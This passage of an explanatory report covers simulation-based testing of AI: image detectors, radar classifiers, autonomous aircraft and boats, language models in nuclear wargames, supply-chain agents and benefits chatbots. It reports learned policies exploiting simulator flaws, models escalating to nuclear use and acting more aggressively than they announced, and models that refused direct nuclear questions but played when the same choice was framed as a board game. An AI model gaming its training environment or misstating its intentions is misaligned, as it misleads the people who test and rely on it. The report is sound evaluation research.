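- Kitware used the detector's own findings in the clear picture as the correct answers, so the score measures consistency, not accuracy. A car that the detector overlooked in clear air does not count as a miss, and finding it later would count as a false alarm.
- The score is an average over four classes of object, and the picture contains one motorcycle and 15 cars. Losing the motorcycle costs as much as losing all the cars.
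- Kitware attributes the early loss of distant objects to fog that is thickest at the horizon. But the printed code gives the haze function no depth information, and without it the function treats the scene as flat. The distant objects probably disappeared first because they were small.

Kitware also put up to 275 simulated water drops on the lens. The score again declined, but less smoothly, because the position of the drops mattered as well as their number. Kitware recommends repeating this test with several random arrangements, since a single run could make a model look better or worse than it is.

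The haze scale has no equivalent in metres of visibility, so the tutorial's advice to take precautions above level 1.5 would not help an operator decide whether to fly. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the company had verified that the software computes what it should but was still comparing the results with real degraded images. Kitware recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, and advises against using it for certification or precise predictions.

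### Testing by height and distance: Archangel

A detection score is more useful to testers if they know where the camera was for every image. For *Archangel*, a project of the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film people standing, kneeling or lying flat, circling them at heights of 15 to 50 metres and radii of 20 to 50 metres. The team also filmed mannequins, and rendered similar scenes in a game engine at heights and radii of 5 to 80 metres. They rendered every combination of 16 heights, 16 radii, 180 viewing angles, four sun positions, eight characters and three poses, about 4.4 million images in total.

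The researchers tested detectors on the real people and arranged the results in a grid by height and radius. A small detector trained on ordinary photographs did fairly well at low heights and failed at high ones. Further training on a small set of mannequin images improved its results at a distance but worsened them close up, a loss that an overall average could have hidden. Adding rendered images to the training set prevented this loss. The detector scored about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale after training on equal amounts of mannequin and rendered images than it had before any extra training.

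The rendered images also let the team test the effect of a single pose. When they left characters lying flat out of the training images, the detector became much worse at finding real people lying flat, while its results for the other two poses hardly changed. An experiment like this is difficult with existing footage, in which pose, distance and background all vary together.

Shen and colleagues used the rendered images only for training, so their results are not evidence that a rendered test gives accurate scores. Anyone comparing a detector's scores on the rendered and real images would also have to check how large a person appears in each. Given the cameras' listed fields of view, a person 1.8 m long lying across the view would span roughly 33 pixels in the rendered images and 40 in the real ones, from a height and radius of 50 metres. The team resized all images to 1,280 pixels before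 running the detector, which changes these figures to about 82 and 39. A difference in scores could then come from the person's size in the image rather than the realism of the rendering.

### Measured and simulated radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle looks so different from different angles that collecting enough real images is often impossible.

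The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a public dataset for studying simulated radar images. It has 1,345 pairs of images, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), and each pair shows the same type of vehicle from the same angle, once measured and once simulated. Differences within a pair therefore come from the simulation, not the viewpoint. Researchers typically train a classifier on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones. The best methods identify about 95% of the vehicles correctly.

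That figure is probably too optimistic for real operations. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. SAMPLE covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and its makers used detailed information about the actual vehicles to match the simulation to them. They also shifted the measured images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching simulated image. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) objects that nobody could do this in the field without already knowing what the vehicle was. One flaw in the simulation may instead have lowered the figure. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) finds the simulated backgrounds too uniform, so their speckle and clutter differ noticeably from the measured ones.

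French researchers have measured how much such choices affect classifiers' scores on real images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) gave two radar simulators the same 3D vehicles and trained classifiers on the output of each. One group of classifiers scored 80.6% on real images and the other 86.4%. The simulators differed mainly in how they searched for and calculated reflections. In the 2026 study, they kept one simulator and changed the ground. Classifiers trained without simulated radar bounces between the vehicle and the ground scored 77.9% on real images. Including the bounces raised the score to 79.4% with perfectly flat simulated ground, and to between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground.

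The same study directly compares simulated tests with a real one. Classifiers trained on all nine kinds of ground scored 87% on 3,203 real images. The researchers then simulated a copy of the real test set for each kind of ground, with the same vehicles and angles. The classifiers averaged 93.6% on these copies, even though the researchers had distorted them to make them harder. The error rate was therefore 6.4% on the simulated tests, about half the 13% on the real one.

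The simulated tests did better at comparing designs. In them, models trained on mixed ground outperformed models trained on a single kind of ground that did not match the test. On real images, mixed training equalled the best single kind. The simulated tests could also vary the ground, whereas the real vehicles had all stood in the same field, as far as the researchers know.

### What simulated images leave out

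Simulation lets a tester change one thing at a time. Real fog tends to come with dull light and wet ground, so a detector that fails on a foggy day may have failed because of any of the three. In a simulation, the tester can add fog and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The results depend on whether the simulated scene includes everything that makes the real task difficult.

Simulated feeds often leave out clutter. Thales trained a classifier on synthetic acoustic images to distinguish a target object from debris. It scored 0.98 on synthetic test images and 0.17 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed targets more than false alarms. The synthetic images had less fine-grained noise than the real ones, and the difference between target and debris was too obvious in them. The size of the drop is uncertain because Thales had only 28 real images of the target. Thales also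 had only synthetic images for setting this classifier's decision threshold, which may account for part of the drop. On a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the classifier scored 1.00 on synthetic images and 0.72 on real ones.

Tests also tend to simulate a clean, new sensor. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes how to simulate dust on a lens, broken pixels, darkened corners and stray light. The dust is simulated as randomly shaped dark spots, and the researchers chose enough of them to darken the picture noticeably. Such a test can show that a model is sensitive to dust, but to predict how often dust will cause a failure, an agency would need records of how dirty its lenses get between cleanings.

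Faults that occur together are harder to test for. Suppose a vehicle differs from its background by 200 electrons per pixel, the background produces 1,000, and the detector needs a difference of at least twice the noise. In clear daylight the noise is about 32 electrons, so the difference is 6.3 times the noise. Haze that halves the contrast reduces this ratio to 3.2, as does dusk with a quarter of the light, so the detector passes both tests. In haze at dusk, the difference is only 1.6 times the noise, and the detector fails. Testers can use the methods for choosing scenarios to search for such combinations, but the simulator has to combine the effects correctly. Kitware warns that applying its alterations one after another may not reproduce the real effects occurring together.

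New camouflage is a problem for any simulator because an opponent can choose materials that nobody has measured. In infrared, a vehicle's appearance also depends on its surface temperature. Kitware's toolkit assumes visible light by default and does not cover the full physics of infrared or radar, but specialised products exist. In December 2026, Halldale's *Taking Field Trials Into the Simulation Lab* reported that the company Tiltan was launching a sensor simulator whose uses include evaluating thermal camouflage. A tester can use such software to try a known material in many conditions, but has to guess how an unknown one reflects and emits heat.

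## What can simulated battles and supply chains show about AI that plans or acts?

Unlike a detector working through a set of test images, an AI that flies an aircraft or orders supplies affects its next input with every decision. Testers cannot prepare all its inputs in advance, so they use a closed-loop simulation. The system receives a description of the situation and chooses an action, the simulator calculates the result, and that result becomes the system's next input. The ACAS X and Mcity tests worked this way. The Department of Defense describes the cycle as observe, orient, decide and act, and considers it a key challenge for testers because no human operator is continuously in control.

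### Accumulating errors and exploited flaws

In a closed loop, a small error in the simulator can grow. If a simulator overstates an aircraft's acceleration by a constant 0.1 metres per second squared, the error in its position after t seconds is:

position error = ½ × 0.1 × t²

The position error grows from 5 centimetres after one second to 5 metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute. A system that keeps measuring its position can correct much of the error. But if the error even once leads it to turn left instead of right, the simulated and real flights will have little in common after that.

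Training can make this worse. In training, a system acquires a rule for choosing actions, called a learned policy, often by trial and error in a simulator. The training rewards whatever scores well, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated aircraft lose too little speed in tight turns, for example, the policy will favour tight turns. It will then spend more time than a human pilot in the conditions that the simulator gets wrong, so comparing the simulator with ordinary human flights could miss the flaw.

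Developers can make a simulator flaw harder to exploit by varying uncertain quantities, such as drag, from run to run. Testers can also replay the tactics the policy uses most in another team's simulator. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the Defense Department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of the environment and the enemy. This would avoid duplicated work, but every system trained in a shared simulator could learn to exploit the same mistake.

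### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved AI from simulated air combat to a real aircraft in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

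A programme statement republished by MilitaryLeak (2023) reported no major issues in the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The programme had expected such differences and said the X-62A let engineers learn from them quickly.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. The flights therefore tested a series of different versions, so nobody can treat them as 21 trials of one system and calculate a failure rate. The number of changed lines does not measure how wrong the simulator was, since engineers were also improving the software in general.

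In September 2023 the X-62A, with two safety pilots in its cockpit, flew its first dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and an error of a tenth of a second in simulating how the controls respond would have changed the distance between them by 176 feet.

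The simulations were therefore good enough to prepare the AI for flight tests with safety pilots. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in a release from Edwards Air Force Base that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that AI testing in the air could begin, and that every lesson applied to any task an autonomous system might have. The claim about lessons is more plausible for the test procedures than for the AI's flying skill, since a policy trained for dogfights has not practised other tasks.

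### A collision between drone boats

The US Navy had a worse experience with autonomous boats. In April 2025, the office that buys them announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels. Three months later, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side and flew over its deck. One boat was from BlackSea and the other from a competitor, Saronic. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. These details come from *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn.

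A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Reuters doesn't mention any earlier simulations, so it is unclear whether the boats had passed a simulated version of the same test. In a simulation where all the software runs on one computer and exchanges messages instantly, communication between two companies' systems cannot break down, so testers would have to delay and drop messages on purpose. They would also have to stop one boat in another's path and include the people who have to react.

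### Language models in wargames

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides, and rules or an umpire determine the results. Researchers have used language models as players to find out what the models might recommend in a crisis.

The most widely reported experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). It consisted of 21 games, with a total of 329 turns, between two fictional nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. The seven scenarios included a contest for minerals and a feared first strike. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without knowing what the other had chosen.

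At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes raises a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, raised it to the highest step. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

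The games also showed behaviour that develops over several turns. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, which built trust, but most of its higher-level moves were more aggressive than announced. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models, and lost all of them. In its eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

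*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The team expanded these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22% of responses, depending on the model.

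These results seem to contradict Payne's, but a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 47% of games:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A rate of about 9% per decision would be enough to produce a rate of 95% per game. The comparison is rough because decisions in a real game depend on earlier ones, but it shows that a rate per game and a rate per answer are very different measures.

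The answers were also unstable. All five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the scenarios have no correct answers.

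Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how easily a user could reduce escalation. A small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each setting. The researchers scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the default prompt. It fell to 3.33 when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to almost 0. When they instead added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the average fell to 2.76 and nuclear actions disappeared. The experiment didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so it provides no evidence on whether the calmer decisions were good ones.

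Their wargame was a simplified version of an earlier one by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), which started much of this research. In that study, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the same eight nations from three starting points: a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. The models chose among 27 actions, and the researchers ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and violent or nuclear actions were rare in most models.

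### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

People who read these results as a warning are concerned about language models advising humans, not launching missiles. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A model that sometimes recommends a nuclear threat and sometimes doesn't when asked the same question could be a dangerous adviser, even if a human makes the final decision.

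Evidence also suggests that the game alone does not explain the escalation. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models responded more aggressively than national security experts to the same US-China crisis. The difference must therefore come from the players or from how each group took part.

The first objection is that a model that escalates in Payne's game may just be playing well, because the rules reward aggression. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins. Threats of a strategic nuclear strike count for much more once either side has used a nuclear weapon. In the first-strike scenario, the models were also told that success "requires decisive nuclear action" and that hesitation meant certain destruction. Payne hid the numerical value of each action so that models could not simply optimise the score, but they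 could still learn from earlier turns that restraint lost ground.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of how the language of a prompt affects a model's choice, creates the same problem deliberately. Its game makes a nuclear launch the best move in every case. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Their moves are useful for comparing languages but are weak evidence of what the models would advise a government that asked directly.

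Games designed differently have produced less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The two nuclear-armed sides avoided war, even when one received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulations in which the model had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. When nuclear strikes occurred, they were usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

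A third explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. If this is right, the tendency is in the model, but the model may be reproducing what strategists write rather than what leaders do. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

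The two sides disagree partly about what sensitivity to a prompt means. Elbaum and Panter are reassured that a few words can make a model less aggressive, while *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) warns that a few words can also make it more aggressive. In its game about control of Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, including the least aggressive, Claude Opus 4.7. One model reached the highest escalation score while telling few lies, because it justified its moves in legal language. Real crises involve deadlines, threats and demands to win, so an agency cannot dismiss a failure just because the prompt contained them, though it can fairly dismiss one that depends on an unrealistic scoring rule.

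League and Dawson ran only a few games per case, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its moves, so they don't know which difference mattered. They propose using one fixed version of a model in one scenario and varying the goals and moves separately. This would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations, an increase in nuclear use from 50% to 70% would be about three times the standard error. But more runs would not remove a bias that the model has in every run. Detecting that would require comparing the model's results with something outside the model, such as human players, historical cases or a game with a known best strategy. Historical cases are difficult to use because the model's training data may include the outcomes. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier.

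For now, wargames are most useful for finding situations where a particular model gives dangerous or inconsistent advice. They are less reliable for ranking models, since GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against a rival but won most games with a deadline. Rankings also changed between topics in Jensen and colleagues' study, where Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Wargames can't show how often a model would fail in a nuclear crisis, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war that the results could be checked against.

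### Supply chains and the beer game

A simulated supply chain is easier to check against reality because organisations record their orders and deliveries. Its state changes only with events such as orders, deliveries and stock reports, so a discrete-event simulation keeps a list of future events in order of time. The computer takes the earliest event, moves the clock to it, updates the stock and adds any resulting events to the list, such as a delivery ten days after an order. It skips the time between events, so it can simulate years of deliveries quickly.

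The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, moves forward one week at a time. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot fill on time. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take weeks. Players often forget about goods already on the way and order too much, so a small change in demand causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, known as the bullwhip effect.

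In the *EnterpriseBench* (2026) version, an AI plays one company and a fixed rule controls the other three. Each week, those three order enough to cover the latest demand, any unfilled orders and the full gap between their stock and a target of 400 units. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. If weekly demand jumps from 100 to 150, a rule-controlled company first orders 200 units. Its stock keeps falling until the extra units arrive, so it orders 250 the next week and 300 the week after. By the sixth week these orders have arrived, its stock is 550, and it orders nothing. An AI's score therefore depends partly on how well it copes with partners that overreact.

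Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four companies to AI agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, and every run had the same rules and prompts:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
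| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The team compared these costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the student teams' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, and more than the student teams' average. An agency that supplies hospitals or troops would care about such a run even if the average cost were low. Thirty runs may also be too few to find the worst cases.

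Long and colleagues traced how the runs with Qwen-3 4B diverged. Customer demand was identical each time, so the variation began with the model's decisions. The retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock that later decisions depend on.

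Asking the model 10 or 100 times per decision and using its most common answer did not make the runs vary less. The team concluded that the agents lacked a stable method for managing stock, which repeated questions could not supply. Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better because it prevented panic orders, and it cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models, but adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone.

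### When two faults coincide

The beer game tests how agents react to each other, but a simpler simulation can test how a supply system reacts to faults. Suppose a depot uses 100 units a day, delivery takes 10 days, and an AI agent reorders when the stock falls to 1,300 units. That stock lasts 13 days, so the delivery normally arrives with three days to spare. Each order is large enough to refill the depot. The tester then delays deliveries to 14 days and stock reports by two days, first separately and then together. When reports are late, the depot has only 1,100 units left by the time the agent reorders.

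| Conditions | Stock when the agent orders | Days the stock lasts | Days until delivery | Days of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1,300 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Slow delivery | 1,300 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Late reports | 1,100 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 1,100 | 11 | 14 | 3 |

Late reports alone cause no shortage because they use up only two of the three spare days. When delivery is also slow, they lengthen the shortage from one day to three. A tester who tried each fault separately would have expected the two together to cause one day of shortage. Reordering at 1,600 units would prevent the shortage in all four cases but would require holding 300 more units.

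The same example shows how a learned policy can exploit a simulator. If every simulated delivery takes exactly 10 days and every report is instant, spare stock costs money and never prevents a shortage. An agent trained to minimise costs in that simulator would learn to reorder at 1,000 units. The simulated depot would never run out of stock, but with both faults the depot would be out of stock for six days.

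The simulation cannot establish how often the two faults coincide, because the tester switched them on. Suppose records show that 10 of every 100 orders arrive slowly and 10 have late reports, but don't show which orders had both faults. If the faults never coincide, the depot will have 10 days of shortage per 100 orders. If they are independent, one order in 100 will have both faults, and there will be 12 days of shortage. If they always coincide, for example because the same storms block roads and cut communications, there will be 30 days of shortage. The agency would have to match its delivery and reporting records order by order to find out which figure applies.

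## What can synthetic records and simulated claimants show about AI in public services?

Testers could check an AI system against a benefits office's records, but the office often cannot share them because they contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Even so, states are adopting AI for benefits work. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that flags possible errors in SNAP cases. SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, helps about 36 million people. Its payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Most states with a rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

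Most SNAP errors are honest mistakes. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes a confusing application process. A stress test should therefore include unusual households and people who misunderstand the questions. Testers use synthetic records for software that checks or decides cases, and simulated claimants for chatbots that advise people.

### How artificial case records are made

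Suppose testers want to include a rare household, such as a 67-year-old raising a grandchild. A policy expert can hand-write rules that specify the household (one pensioner, one child aged 5 to 15, a pension and no wages), and a program fills in the amounts. The program can generate as many of these records as the testers need, but how well the fields fit together depends on how well the expert understands such families. The test will also include only the households the expert thought of.

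Rules can also generate questions. *TRACE* (2026) tests chatbots on 1,000 synthetic queries about food pantries and works out the correct answers by filtering a directory, which makes marking easy. However, someone looking for food usually needs a nearby pantry that is open and will serve them, and only 90 of the queries combine a location with opening hours or eligibility.

Statistical methods start from real records. The simplest ones, which draw each field separately, can badly misjudge rare combinations. Suppose 10% of claimants are over 65 and 40% have a child at home, but only 0.2% are both. Drawing the fields separately would produce the combination in 4% of records, 20 times too often. A better model also stores how pairs of fields vary together. It would get the number of these claimants roughly right but might still give them the rents of typical parents, because that link involves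 age, children and rent together.

A generative model, such as a neural network trained on real records, can learn links between many fields without anyone listing them. It learns them best where it has many examples. A set of 100,000 records would include only 200 of these grandparents, so the model might produce too few of them or blend them with ordinary families. GovTech lists creating extra records for under-represented groups as one use of synthetic data, but those records would repeat any mistake the model made about the original 200.

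### Privacy against fidelity

Unusual records are also the most likely to identify someone. If only one 67-year-old in a town is raising four grandchildren, a synthetic copy of her record would reveal her income to anyone who knows the family. Agencies prevent this by deleting rare combinations, merging them into broader categories or adding random noise.

Differential privacy is a formal version of the noise method. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. In a common form, each count gets noise of this typical size, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy:

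standard deviation of the noise = √2 / ε

With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14, whatever the size of the group. A count of 3,000 households hardly changes, but a count of three could easily become zero or 20. A generator trained on the noisy counts will therefore reproduce common types of household well but may lose the unusual ones.

GovTech explains that the NHS chose simple statistics over machine learning for its artificial datasets partly to protect privacy. Researchers use the datasets to learn the fields and approximate values before they apply for real patient data. Such records can show whether software accepts the right format, but they reveal little about how it handles unusual patients.

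An agency can avoid part of the conflict by asking experts to write the unusual households by hand, since an invented family has no privacy to protect. The agency can use these households to find failures, but not to estimate how often they occur.

### Synthetic test data for small groups

Even an agency that can test on its real records may have very few from a small group. If a system makes mistakes on 4 of 20 such records, the estimated failure rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues propose training a generative model to produce a larger test set for the group. In their experiments, this method estimated performance on minority groups more accurately than real test data alone. The method also gives a range around each estimate.

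With 10,000 synthetic records, the standard error due to sampling would fall to 0.4 points. However, the generator may have learned about the group from only a few real records. It can do better than those records alone if it also learns patterns from larger groups, such as how rent rises with income, and the small group follows the same patterns. If the small group differs, all 10,000 records will contain the same error, and the 0.4 points will greatly understate the uncertainty.

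### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester gives the system two records that differ in one attribute and compares the results. If the attribute should make a difference, the results must differ as the rules require.

SNAP's age rules are a good subject for such a test. Ponak, in *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, explains that people are exempt from the general work requirements at 60, while a separate time limit applies through age 64. The time limit stops benefits after three months for adults without dependants who do not work enough hours. In Ponak's pilot of 30 questions, small language models struggled with the difference between the two rules. A tester could take the record of a single, unemployed adult with no children or disability and change only the age:

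| Age | General work requirements | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Apply | Applies |
| 60 | Exempt | Applies |
| 64 | Exempt | Applies |
| 65 | Exempt | Exempt |

Raising a simulated claimant's age from 59 to 60 should change only the chatbot's answer about work requirements, and raising it from 64 to 65 should change only the answer about the time limit. A chatbot that confuses the two rules might tell a 60-year-old that neither applies, and that person could then lose benefits after three months. A tester who compared only a 59-year-old with a 65-year-old would miss the error, because both answers should change between those ages.

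If the attribute should make no difference, both records should get the same result. Suppose a tester gives an error-flagging tool 1,000 pairs of records that are identical except for the applicant's name. The tool flags both records in 80 pairs, neither in 880, only the one with name A in 30 and only the one with name B in 10. It has flagged 11% of the records with name A and 9% of those with name B. If the name had no effect, the 40 pairs with different results should split about evenly. The actual split is about three standard errors from even:

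(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the same rates of 11% and 9% would be only 1.5 standard errors apart. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both records in a pair have the same income, rent and family. Some of the 40 differences may be random, especially if the tool uses a language model, but random differences would not favour one name.

Changing only one field in a synthetic record can create an implausible person. If a tester changes only a 45-year-old's age to 20, the record may still contain 25 years of employment and an 18-year-old child. A flagging tool could respond to the contradiction, and the tester would mistake this for a response to age. But if the tester also edits the job history and children to match, the records differ in several ways, and age may not be the cause of a different result. Small changes, such as 59 to 60,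 mostly avoid this problem. For large changes, the tester can run the record with and without those edits and report how much the result depends on the other fields.

Even a small change to a record can affect several rules at once, so the tester has to work out the correct answer again for the whole record. For example, SNAP treats people as elderly from age 60 and lets them deduct some medical costs, so a 60-year-old with medical bills may also qualify for more money.

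### From single questions to conversations

Chatbots need a different kind of test because users can type anything. The simplest approach is to send one question at a time. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute sent models more than 22,000 prompts resembling citizens' questions and compared the answers with official UK sources. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. One model wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

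People rarely put every relevant fact in their first question, so a good adviser has to ask for more. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested how well models could determine eligibility for several overlapping benefits by questioning a user. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 35.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly granted eligibility.

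### Public Benefits Bench

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can advise people about SNAP. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, wrote its 459 scenarios, which cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. They range from deciding whether to apply to disputing a fraud investigation. Each scenario has an opening question, background about the person and a list of about seven points that a reliable answer should satisfy. SNAP policy experts checked these lists. A model's published score is the share of points its answers satisfied across 230 randomly chosen scenarios.

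GPT-5.5 plays the SNAP beneficiary and Claude Opus 4.7 marks the answers. Before choosing a marker, Vals AI compared four models with human experts on 124 points. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the experts' marks most often, on 80.6% of points. It marked 15 points as failed that the experts passed, and 7 as passed that the experts failed, so its marks on this sample were 6 to 7 percentage points lower than theirs.

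Vals AI tested each model in four formats. The averages differ between the version that Vals AI published on 9 June 2026 and the current version:

| Format | June version (13 models) | Version 1.1 (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no web search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| One answer, with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no web search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

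In version 1.1, allowing conversation and web search raised the average score by 30 points, while only 23 points separated the best and worst models in that format. It also changed the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first when models gave one answer without search, but seventh when they had both conversation and search. MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh to second. In the June version, the format raised the average by only 13 points, which was still more than the gap between most pairs of models.

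The benefit of conversation is uncertain because the two versions give very different estimates. Without search, conversation added about 7 points in the June version and 24.5 in version 1.1. Vals AI describes its method in the same words in both versions, so the reason for the change is unclear. An agency should not assume that a conversational chatbot would bring it either gain.

Vals AI thinks conversation helps because models can ask follow-up questions, as a caseworker would. But in its published sample conversation, about how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri, the simulated beneficiary asked all the follow-up questions. The beneficiary's background notes included reminders, such as one to mention the notice period before benefits expire, and the beneficiary then asked how the notice would arrive. If the notes resemble the points models are marked on, the simulated beneficiary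 may be leading models towards those points. Models would then gain less from conversation with a real person, who has no such notes.

### Reading the scores

Vals AI has since tested newer models in the format with both conversation and search. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and Wonder Full with 73.75%. Claude Opus 5 was still first, at 77%, on the *Vals Public Sector* page after an update in November. The model averaged 30 minutes per question, much too long for a live chat.

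The score counts marking points, so a model could get 77% by omitting a minor detail from most answers or by giving seriously wrong advice in some of them. That score does not mean that 23% of people would get a wrong answer. In its June summary, Vals AI mistakenly equated a score of 71.7% with incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. It plans to classify questions by their stakes, since misleading someone about eligibility does more harm than failing to tell them an office's opening hours. California and New York also have a disproportionate share of the questions, so the average does not estimate the failure rate for any particular state.

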